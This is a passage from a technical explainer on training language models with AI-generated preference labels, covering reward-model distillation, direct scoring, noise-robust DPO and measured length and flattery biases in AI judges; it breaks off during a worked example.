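loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

When q = 1, this is the same as the loss for human labels. For other values, the slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap is p − q, so training widens the gap when p is below q, narrows it when p is above q, and stops changing it when they are equal. For example, a reward model that scores A 2 points higher gives it an 88% chance of winning, and training on a label of 0.65 narrows that gap towards 0.62.

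Training of this kind copies the judge. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, splits the cross-entropy into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The entropy H(q) measures the judge's uncertainty and doesn't depend on the reward model, so training can lower the loss only by bringing p closer to q. Researchers call this *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger "teacher". Liu and colleagues describe it in statistical terms as replacing the human comparison probability with the AI's.

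The reward model copies the judge's preferences imperfectly. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.6. Each preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, but the three gaps must add up to zero, so the reward model fits best by scoring all three answers equally. A small reward model may also miss distinctions that a large judge makes. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the reward models matched human preferences on 74.2% of held-out summary pairs, 67.8% of helpfulness pairs and 69.7% of harmlessness pairs, 1 to 4 percentage points below the judge's own agreement rates. The difference is largest for summaries, but the judge's test was also easier there.

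With this method, the judge labels the pairs before reinforcement learning begins. Developers can use a large judge because it processes each pair only once or twice, and a small reward model then scores answers quickly throughout training. The reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers change, so developers have to label new pairs and retrain it at intervals.

### Scoring answers during training

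Lee and colleagues' alternative, *direct RLAIF*, uses the judge's ratings as the reward, so there is no reward model to become outdated. The judge reads a prompt and a single answer and rates the answer from 1 to 10. The researchers average the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, and rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the average is 7.1, or 0.36 after a linear rescaling. The average preserves small differences between answers. If the judge gave only its most likely score, many answers would get a 7 and the policy would have nothing to learn from comparing them.

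Direct scoring requires the judge to read every answer the policy writes during training. For summaries, Lee and colleagues trained on about 117,000 Reddit posts and went through them eight times, so the judge read over 900,000 answers if the policy wrote one per post each time. Labelling all 92,000 preference pairs in both orders takes only 184,000 readings, and the developer can reuse the labels when restarting training with other settings. The researchers reduced the computation needed for direct scoring by using the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge. Direct scoring also trains the policy on the judge's own scores, so the policy is rewarded for any kind of answer the judge overrates.

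### Training the judge to reason

Without further training, a judge model's only information about a particular set of preferences is what the prompt describes. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) trained a judge on preference pairs, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The simplest version learns to output the correct verdict token. A second version writes its reasoning first, which is harder to train because preference datasets contain verdicts but no reasoning to imitate.

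The researchers had the model write several chains of reasoning for each pair and checked which chains ended in the labelled verdict. Fine-tuning on only the successful chains did not improve accuracy on held-out pairs, which was 67.8% before and 67.4% after. Applying DPO, with a successful chain as the winner and an unsuccessful one as the loser, raised accuracy to 73.9%. Training apparently needed to include the unsuccessful chains as well.

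In one example, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other names sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge repeatedly calls the second answer more detailed and picks it. The trained judge also notes that the first answer lacks detail, but picks it because the user asked for two.

Mahan and colleagues trained models on two datasets, UltraFeedback for general instructions and UltraInteract for mathematics, code and logic. They tested each model on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. The last column shows accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs after training on UltraInteract.

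| Source of the verdict | UltraFeedback | UltraInteract | New reasoning pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, with reasoning | 67.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 73–74% | about 94% | below 50% |
| Judge trained to give a verdict only | 73–74% | about 94% | 70.8% |
| Judge trained to reason, with DPO | 73.9% | 90.2% | 87.2% |

On familiar pairs, the untrained judge trailed the trained reward models by 9% to 36% in relative terms, or about 6 to 25 percentage points. The smaller gap comes from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, so it shows that a small untrained model agrees with GPT-4 less often than a model trained on GPT-4's labels does. It is not evidence about human preferences.

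The last column matters more for a policy that changes during training. On reasoning pairs from another source, the ordinary reward model did worse than guessing, while the judge trained to reason beat the untrained judge by more than 10 points. On RewardBench's other categories, training lowered the judge's accuracy from 78.0% to 75.0%. Mahan and colleagues measured only accuracy on pairs and did not train a policy, so it is not known whether the advantage would remain after reinforcement learning.

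A judge of this kind outputs a preference, which has to be converted into a number for reinforcement learning. One way is to compare each of the policy's answers with a fixed reference answer and use log(p / (1 − p)) as the reward, where p is the probability that the policy's answer wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this equals the difference in reward between the two answers, so a 90% chance of winning gives a reward of 2.2. Using such a judge is the slowest of the three methods because it writes a paragraph or more about every answer. The accuracies in the table come from a majority vote over 32 such paragraphs. Voting raised accuracy by 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on RewardBench. Few developers would use 32 times the computation during training for that gain.

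Ordinary reward models can also generalise well if their training pairs are good enough. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 70.4% for GPT-4o and 70.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as unaided judges. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the correct answer to hard problems, it scored 80.0%, below the 86.2% of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. The reward model's developer reported these results, and all the judges date from early 2025 or earlier. The results suggest that general judges have their clearest advantage when the task is to identify a correct solution, while trained reward models have theirs when the task is to predict which answer people prefer.

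### The 2023 comparison with human raters

Developers want a better policy, and accuracy on preference pairs is only a stand-in for that. In experiments first published in 2023, Lee and colleagues compared policies using human ratings. They had the largest PaLM 2 model relabel pairs that people had already labeled, then trained one reward model on each set of labels and one policy against each reward model. The policies and reward models were all the smallest PaLM 2 size. The baseline was the policy before reinforcement learning.

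Three raters ranked the answers to each prompt without knowing a correct order, and could not declare ties. They preferred longer answers, and the summaries averaged 164 characters for RLAIF and 161 for RLHF, compared with 132 for the baseline. The researchers therefore also fitted a logistic regression of the raters' choices on the ratio of the two lengths, and used it to predict the win rate at equal length. The table gives these adjusted rates in brackets where the researchers reported them.

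| Comparison | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF beats baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| RLHF beats baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| RLAIF beats RLHF | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |
| RLAIF with smallest judge beats baseline | 68% (59%) | – |
| Direct scoring with smallest judge beats baseline | 74% (65%) | 66% |
| Direct scoring beats labels from the same judge | 60% (56%) | – |
| Human and AI labels together beat baseline | 71% (61%) | – |
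| Human and AI labels together beat RLHF | 48% (46%) | – |

RLAIF and RLHF were statistically indistinguishable on both tasks. For harmlessness, raters judged each answer separately and found 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless, compared with 76% of RLHF's and 64% of the baseline's. RLAIF's 12-point lead over RLHF was significant and was not due to answer length. However, the raters did not check whether the harmless answers were also useful, so a policy that refused every request would score very well.

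The equal results are surprising because the reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate at predicting human verdicts than those trained on human labels, by 5 points on summaries, 8 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness. Accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor guide to which reward model would train the better policy. This was even clearer when two policies were trained on labels from different prompts. Raters preferred the policy with the better labels 59% of the time, although its reward model matched human verdicts on only 74.2% of held-out pairs, against 77.9% for the other.

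The judge's size affected the trained policy less than one would expect from the agreement rates. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people 15 points less often than the largest, but the policy trained on its labels beat the baseline nearly as often as the policy trained on the largest model's labels, and exactly as often after the length adjustment. Direct scoring by the small judge did better still. Lee and colleagues credit the fact that direct scoring needs no distillation step and no reward model that can go stale. Another possible reason is that scoring one answer at a time avoids the small judge's strong position bias.

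Combining AI and human labels did not help. The policy trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in that experiment, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that other combinations might work, such as training on AI labels first, then collecting human labels on the resulting policy's answers.

The comparison warrants caution because the human-label arm also used AI feedback, and because the policies were small models doing fairly simple tasks. The researchers chose the final version of every policy partly by asking a language model which candidates beat the baseline. They noticed that RLHF summaries sometimes included plausible but invented details, such as an author's age, while RLAIF summaries sometimes had run-on sentences or ended with a question the author had never asked. When raters scored 70 examples for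 accuracy, coverage and coherence, the differences were not significant.

### Better feedback or a better teacher?

RLAIF can beat its baseline because the baseline was fine-tuned on a weaker model's answers, which has little to do with preferences. In many open projects of 2023, developers first fine-tuned a model on answers written by GPT-3.5, then improved it with feedback from GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when GPT-4 writes the fine-tuning answers instead.

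Both groups of models trained on the same prompts. One group learned by imitating GPT-4's answers to all of them. The other first imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's preference labels for the remaining 90%. GPT-4 also graded the results by comparing each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. This favours the models trained on feedback, because GPT-4 labelled their training data and graded their answers using the same judging prompt.

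AI feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5 for every base model except the weakest, Llama 7B. Imitating GPT-4 did at least as well as AI feedback for every base model. When the researchers also used GPT-4's answers for the initial 10%, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude as teacher and judge. Most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from introducing a stronger model.

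Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible cause with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Preference training reweights answers the student already gives, so if the student almost never gives an excellent answer, the data contain none to reinforce. Imitation moves the student straight to the teacher's level. The toy problem only loosely matches the real experiments, in which the researchers put one of the teacher's answers in every pair because they found that this worked better.

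People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, but Sharma and colleagues point out that the reverse can be true for a language model. A model acting as judge has to read the prompt and both answers, which can cost more than writing an answer. A developer with access to a stronger model should therefore try training on that model's answers before building a system for AI feedback.

The objection applies to part of Lee and colleagues' results. Their summarisation baseline had learned from summaries by Reddit users, and raters preferred RLAIF's summaries to the users' own 79% of the time. These demonstrations were weak, and the judge was a much larger model. Training the policy on the judge's own summaries might have done as well, but the researchers did not try it. But a stronger teacher cannot explain the helpfulness result with direct scoring, because the judge and the starting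 policy were the same model. The trained policy still beat the starting policy 66% of the time. Imitating a stronger model is also not an option for developers at the frontier, who don't have one.

Sharma and colleagues used no human labels, so their experiments don't compare AI preferences with human ones. They also doubt that the finding carries over to RLHF, because people paid to write answers often write worse ones than they would choose from several. This leaves preference training more room to improve the model.

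### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments compare the two sources at equal budgets instead of on the same pairs. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the preferred answers in each dataset, then applied DPO to the pairs. For helpfulness, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 AI-labelled ones. At every budget up to $1,000 where the researchers tested both sources, models trained on AI-labelled data did at least as well as those trained on human-labelled data.

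Most of the improvement from AI-labelled data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and adding more data could do harm. At the $1,000 level, Olmo-3-7B's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Human-labelled data kept improving the models as more was added. With 10,000 pairs, at an estimated cost of $13,000, the human-labelled HelpSteer3 dataset overtook the best AI-labelled result on helpfulness for two of the three models. On summaries, human-labelled data never matched AI-labelled data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best win rates were 72% with AI-labelled data and 59% with human-labelled data.

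The two summary datasets contain different answers as well as different labels, so the results don't show that AI labels are better for summaries. The human-labelled summaries date from 2020, while a much newer language model wrote the AI-labelled ones. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred summaries in its dataset, and the test compared its summaries with preferred ones from the 2020 dataset. A model that imitated the 2020 summaries perfectly would win about half the time, which is close to what the models trained on human labels achieved. As in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, the source of the answers may explain more of the difference in results than the source of the labels.

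The human-labeled datasets also varied greatly. One of them, SHP, infers preferences from Reddit scores, and every model trained on it did worse than the same model without that training. Lee and colleagues had also tried SHP and found no meaningful gain from either human or AI labels after adjusting for length. Reddit scores reflect jokes and timing as well as helpfulness, and forum comments are a poor model for an assistant's answers.

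Mixing also failed to help when Banerjee and colleagues divided $13,000 between the two sources, with 95% to 99% going to human data. Because AI labels are so cheap, even the 99% split bought more AI-labelled pairs than human-labelled ones. Llama's summaries won between 52% and 56% of the time with mixed data, below the result from either source alone. On average over repeated runs, no mixture beat the better single source. Both experiments pooled the data, so they provide little evidence about methods that use the two kinds of label for different purposes.

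A language model graded these results. On a small sample, it agreed with each of two researchers 66% to 78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a small comparison of AI and human graders. Four AI judges and a group of non-expert annotators compared a policy before and after training on rewards from prompted language models. By majority vote, the judges gave the trained policy 63.3% wins and 13.3% losses, and the annotators gave it 50.7% wins and 8.7% losses. The annotators declared far more ties, but when they had a preference, they chose the trained policy 85% of the time, compared with 83% for the judges. AI graders may therefore overstate how often an improvement is noticeable but still be right about its direction.

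*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares how preference data checked by language models and by people affects a reward model. The developers started with a small, clean dataset and added public preference pairs that one or the other had checked. Checking by language models raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while checking by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs with human labels before they decided raised the score by a further 0.9 points.

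The advantage of human labels depended heavily on how the annotators worked. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4, which is within the variation between the samples of data. Annotators who also had a language model's notes on what to look for raised it to 72.1. Those who could also use search engines, run code and consult AI assistants raised it to 74.2. On this evidence, a person who labels in a minute without tools adds hardly more than an AI judge does, and labels are valuable when somebody has verified them.

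### What laboratories disclose

*Skywork-Reward-V2* calls these tool-assisted verdicts human annotation because a person makes the final decision and is not allowed to leave it to a language model. Other laboratories may define the term differently, so "human preference data" in a report does not necessarily mean unaided human judgement. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people took part in eight rounds that built up about a million pairs. Language models and reward models then filtered tens of millions more without human help, and the final models trained on 26 million pairs.

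Lambert finds that answers from stronger models have largely replaced human-written demonstrations, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. For preference data, academic studies report that AI labels perform about as well as human ones, yet frontier laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models. Nvidia combines human preferences bought from the data vendor Scale AI with feedback from language models, in work that includes Nemotron Nano 3.

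Several laboratories have also adopted a method that avoids the choice Sharma and colleagues posed between imitation and feedback. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes an answer and a teacher model assesses every token of it. The signal for each token is

log π_T(token) − log π_θ(token)

where π_T is the teacher's probability for that token and π_θ the student's. If the teacher would have written the token with probability 0.4 and the student with probability 0.1, the signal is +1.4 and the student becomes more likely to write it. The student learns from its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, but gets a correction at every step instead of one score at the end. According to Lambert, Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all used new forms of distillation. The method needs the teacher's token probabilities, and often requires both models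 to divide text into the same tokens, so it suits laboratories that own their teachers.

Frontier laboratories do not disclose what share of their preference data comes from people. Lambert gives no figure for any frontier model, and knows of no study of the best balance between human and AI data across a broad range of tasks. One common explanation for the continued spending on human data is that it gives developers finer control over a product's behaviour or a model's personality, but no one has published a test of this. The laboratories may have internal results that justify the expense, or they may be buying human data to guard against errors in AI labels that their own tests would miss. Lambert advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add human data as the operation grows.

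## Telling random errors in AI labels from systematic ones

If an AI judge agrees with people on 75% of preference pairs, that rate doesn't show whether more AI labels would average out the disagreements on the other 25%.

### What random flips cost

Suppose a person would prefer answer A with probability p. The judge gives the same verdict as such a person, except that it reverses a share e of its verdicts at random. A then wins either when the person would choose A and no flip occurs, or when the person would choose B and a flip does:

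observed probability = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.70 and e = 0.20, this gives 0.62. Flips multiply the better answer's lead over 50% by 1 − 2e, so it still gets most of the labels for any e below one half. Here the lead falls from 20 points to 12, or 0.6 of its original size. Chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs roughly 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many labels to detect the smaller lead as reliably. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, 280,000 AI labels with this error rate would cost about $5,400 at most, a small fraction of the price of 100,000 human ones.

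Random flips also compress the reward scale. If the judge reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, no answer can win more than 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. A true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.57, and a true gap of 3 shrinks to 1.22. The better answer still gets the higher reward, but a policy trained with the same KL penalty moves less towards it.

### A loss that undoes the flips

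Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for flips inside the loss. Let L be the ordinary DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and L_rev the loss with winner and loser exchanged. They minimise

corrected loss = [(1 − e) L − e L_rev] / (1 − 2e)

A correct label, which has probability 1 − e, contributes this expression. A flipped label, which has probability e, contributes the same expression with L and L_rev exchanged. In the average, the L_rev terms cancel and the L terms add up to [(1 − e)² − e²] L / (1 − 2e), which equals L, so the corrected loss on noisy labels equals, on average, the ordinary loss on clean ones. The same correction works for a reward model's loss.

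Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the policy's parameters is at most a constant times

1/(1 − 2e) · √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. This is the rate from Zhu and colleagues' theorem, multiplied by the cost of the flips. As e approaches one half, the weights in the loss and the number of labels required both grow without limit:

| Flip rate e | Weight on L | Weight on L_rev | Labels needed, relative to clean ones |
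|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.6 times |
| 0.20 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2.8 times |
| 0.40 | 3 | −2 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 100 times |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 2,500 times |

At one half the labels are coin tosses and contain no information.

The theorem assumes that the developer knows e and that e is the same for every pair. It also assumes that the policy's log-probabilities are a weighted sum of fixed features, and that the starting policy's answers vary in all of those features. For a general neural network, the bound has an extra term that more data does not remove.

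In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier stood in for the true reward, and the researchers flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs. They also tested a "conservative" loss that practitioners had been using, (1 − e) L + e L_rev, which amounts to training on a soft label of 1 − e. These are the average sentiment scores after training:

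| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The conservative loss has the wrong target because it mixes in reversed labels a second time. In the example with p = 0.70 and e = 0.20, it would lower the estimate from 0.62 to 0.57, while the corrected loss restores it to 0.70. The researchers had removed all pairs with similar sentiment scores, which made the task easy, so 10,000 labels were enough even at a flip rate of 40%.

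Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the flip rate e by cross-validation. A developer who has two human labels for each pair can estimate it directly. If two people disagree on a share h of pairs, a judge that labels like a third person but with random flips at rate e will disagree with either of them on a share h + e(1 − 2h). With 25% disagreement between people and 30% between judge and person, e is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10. If the judge agrees with people at least as often as they agree with each other, as GPT-4 did on UltraFeedback, the estimate is zero or negative. Such a judge's labels are less noisy than a single person's, so the loss has little random error to correct.

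### When the flip rate varies

A constant flip rate is a strong assumption. A judge will rarely err when one answer ignores an explicit instruction, but it may often err when both answers are reasonable. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore lets the flip probability depend on the content of the pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more errors whatever the source of the labels.

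The noisy labels alone are generally not enough to estimate such varying rates. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates them using a small clean set, 5% of the data in its experiments. It trains a second model to predict each answer's flip rates. The model is adjusted until the noisy labels, with the predicted flips undone, resemble the clean labels on similar texts. *CleanRM* then applies a corrected loss like Chowdhury and colleagues', but with separate rates for each answer.

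On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, the reward model's R² was 0.343 with individual flip rates, 0.100 with a single global rate and −0.187 with no correction. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average.) On UltraFeedback, individual rates helped less, with an R² of 0.483 against 0.423 for a global rate. Pan and colleagues created the flips themselves and made the rates vary, so a single rate was bound to fit badly. The size of the gain is therefore little evidence of how much individual rates would help with real judges. So far, their method works only on ratings of single answers, not on preference pairs.

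A ranking can reverse when the judge errs more often in one direction than in the other. Varying error rates alone do not reverse it. If every rate is below one half and the same in both directions, the better answer still wins each comparison.

### A judge that likes length

For example, an AI judge might flip no labels at random but favour longer answers. Suppose people prefer a short answer to a longer one by 0.5 on the reward scale, so 62% of them choose it. The judge scores both answers as people do, then adds 0.8 to the longer one. This puts the longer answer 0.3 ahead, so the judge picks it 57% of the time.

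A judge with no length bias but a 20% flip rate would pick the short answer 57% of the time, while the length-biased judge picks it 43% of the time. Over 101 labels on pairs like this one, the judge with random flips has about a 93% chance of giving the short answer a majority, and the length-biased judge has the same chance of giving the long answer a majority. With 1,001 labels, the length-biased judge has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving the short answer a majority, so the additional labels make the wrong ranking nearly certain.

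The corrected loss increases the error here. If a developer assumed that the judge flipped 20% of labels at random, the correction would lower the short answer's share from 42.6% to (0.426 − 0.20)/0.60, or about 38%, and raise the long answer's from 57% to 62%.

A judge's rate of agreement with people does not show whether its errors are random or systematic. For example, two AI judges might label the same pairs, in which people chose the longer answer half the time. The first judge is wrong on 25% of the pairs, whichever answer people chose. The second is wrong on 10% of the pairs where people chose the longer answer and on 40% of those where they chose the shorter. Both agree with people 75% of the time, but the second picks the longer answer in 65% of all pairs. A reward model whose only input was which answer was longer would learn a length bonus of 0.62 from the second judge's labels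 and none from the first's.

### How large the biases are

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured 12 biases in 18 judges and reward models. They took human-labelled pairs of answers and made changes that should not affect the verdict. For most biases, a language model added a feature to the worse answer, such as length or an invented authority, and removed the same feature from the better one. For others, they changed only the setting, for instance by stating that 90% of people preferred the worse answer. A strong model checked most of the rewritten pairs, and the researchers dropped those where the better answer no longer seemed better. They then counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

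| Judge or reward model | Accuracy before the change | Correct verdicts lost, all biases | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 41.2% | 22.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 66.0% | 41.1% |
| Auto-J-13B, trained to judge | 65.6% | 38.5% | 73.8% | 61.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 11.4% | 15.5% | 20.4% |
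| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 23.3% | 38.2% | 35.2% |

The reward models in the last two rows are the same size and almost equally accurate, but one loses twice as many correct verdicts as the other. A developer comparing only their accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

Some of these lost verdicts are random. Any change to a prompt will flip a few close decisions, but random flips should correct about as many verdicts as they spoil. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts went from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, a net loss of 22 points of accuracy. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the counts were 384 and 291, a net loss of 2 points. So most of Claude's 10.2% loss is either random or the result of biases in opposite directions. I would also discount the tests of gender and race, in which reward models lost up to 55% of their correct verdicts. The researchers put a phrase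 such as "I am a woman" at the start of the better answer, and a reward model may score that answer lower simply because it is an odd way for an assistant to begin.

A bias can also run in an unexpected direction. Soumik found that most of the five judges favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares reward models on school mathematics problems where either the right or the wrong solution is the wordy one. An older model based on DeBERTa picked the right solution 84% of the time when it was wordy and 50% when it was concise. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model showed the reverse pattern, picking the right solution 71% of the time when it was wordy and 85% when it was concise. Subtracting a standard length penalty would make the Skywork model worse.

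Comparing a model's choices with human preferences is a better test for systematic error than assuming that a feature should not matter, since people may have good reasons for liking it. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues made pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of the tests. Reward models disagreed with it more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness but only about 15% of the time on lists, which people also liked. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

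A conflict rate of 39.4% would not prove much on its own, because two people disagree on 20–40% of ordinary pairs. The direction of the conflicts is stronger evidence. On average, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The bias seems to grow during training. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, but the trained models showed a strong preference for jargon.

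The newest judges do better, at least when one answer is clearly more correct. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 15 judges sets of 30 answers built from true and false statements, half of them padded with authoritative-sounding clauses that added nothing. Five answers in each set were entirely correct. Ranking by Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts recovered 50% of these, and ranking by GPT-4o-mini's recovered 56%. Ranking by the verdicts of GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered all of them. Answers of nearly equal substance remain harder to judge, and GPT-5.5 showed its bias toward citation markers on pairs of that kind in Zhao and colleagues' test.

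### Preferences inherited from the base model

Some systematic errors come from the pretrained language model that a reward model is built on, not from the labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that a reward model keeps some of that model's leanings. They had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to give higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama tended to favor words about individual achievement and autonomy, such as "freedom". Among their ten top-scoring words, Gemma-based models had on average five about relationships and none about achievement or autonomy, while Llama-based models had 3.7 and 2.3.

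The researchers then trained their own reward models from both base models, with identical preference data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training on 77,000 pairs, then stopped narrowing. With a different dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the gap. A reward model built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. The differences probably persist because few preference pairs compare anything like "love" with "freedom", so the starting model determines which one the reward model prefers. One-word answers are very different from real conversations, and the study doesn't show how much the difference affects a trained policy. Still, a developer can have perfect labels and get a reward model with preferences that nobody expressed.

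### When more comparisons cannot settle it

A developer who suspects a taste for length might try to estimate it from the judge's own verdicts and subtract it. The natural model adds two terms to Bradley–Terry:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ)

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is its length, c is the judge's bias toward longer answers, and κ is the judge's bias toward the answer shown first. Xu and colleagues prove that no number of comparisons can determine c.

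The proof is that adding δx to the quality of every answer and subtracting δ from c leaves every probability unchanged. In the earlier example, the judge picks the long answer 57% of the time. The short answer might be better by 0.5 while the judge adds 0.8 for length, or the long answer might be better by 0.3 while the judge adds nothing for length. Both explanations predict 57%, and they also agree on every other comparison if the qualities of the other answers shift in the same way. The developer can separate the position effect κ from quality by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders.

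Xu and colleagues checked the result on 48 sets of real verdicts. They moved c by up to one unit in either direction, refitted the qualities and found that the fit stayed the same to four decimal places, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Their proof gives each answer its own free quality parameter, but a reward model has much the same problem because it learns one score per answer, which is the sum of the answer's quality and the judge's taste.

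Statistical software will still return an estimate of c, because the fitting procedure includes a prior that in effect assumes quality and length are unrelated. It therefore counts as bias whatever part of an answer's apparent quality rises with its length. That assumption held by design in the sets of true and false statements, where the correction raised Llama-3.1-8B's recovery of the five best answers from 50% to 82%. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tend to be better, and the same correction lowered recovery of the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, where GPT-4's rankings serve as the truth, recovery fell from 0.58 to 0.52. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and length reached somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

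Bharadwaj and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when they trained reward models on extra pairs in which an answer with the unwanted feature always lost. On average, the rate at which the models disagreed with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not been overrating those two features, so the extra training made them penalize both too heavily.

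One solution is to write the same content at two lengths and have the judge compare the versions. If both have the same quality, θ cancels and the verdict depends only on c and κ. Xu and colleagues found that this method can measure c with as few as eight pieces of content. But equal quality is an assumption, and testing it requires asking readers whether they like the longer version as much as the judge does.

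The other way is to use trusted labels. Xu and colleagues apply the correction only if the corrected ranking matches a few of these labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. With ten labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but the trials used only 60 independent sets of answers, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The rule was cautious, applying a useful correction in 34% of trials with ten labels and 59% with 40.

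### A test on 400 human-labelled pairs

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) proposed measuring verbosity bias by comparing the judge's choices with people's. The measure is the judge's error rate on pairs where people chose the shorter answer, minus its error rate on pairs where they chose the longer one. On Anthropic's human-labelled conversations, the result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

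This measure can show bias where there is none. Suppose people choose the longer answer 60% of the time on every pair, and the judge independently does the same. The judge then contradicts 60% of the human votes for shorter answers and 40% of the votes for longer ones, a difference of 0.20, even though it favors longer answers exactly as much as people do. People tended to choose longer answers in the conversations that Saito and colleagues used, so part of the bias they report may come from this effect.

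Comparing the *numbers* of disagreements in each direction avoids the problem, since a judge with human tastes should err equally often both ways. A developer can do this in four steps:

1. Draw about 400 pairs at random from those the reward model will train on, and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
2. Run the judge on the same pairs with its final prompt, in both orders.
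3. Count the pairs where the judge chose the longer answer and people the shorter (b), and those where the reverse happened (c).
4. Compute z = (b − c)/√(b + c). A value beyond 2 or −2 is hard to put down to chance.

Here is a made-up result:

| | Judge chose longer | Judge chose shorter |
|---|---|---|
| People chose longer | 198 | 22 |
| People chose shorter | 72 | 108 |

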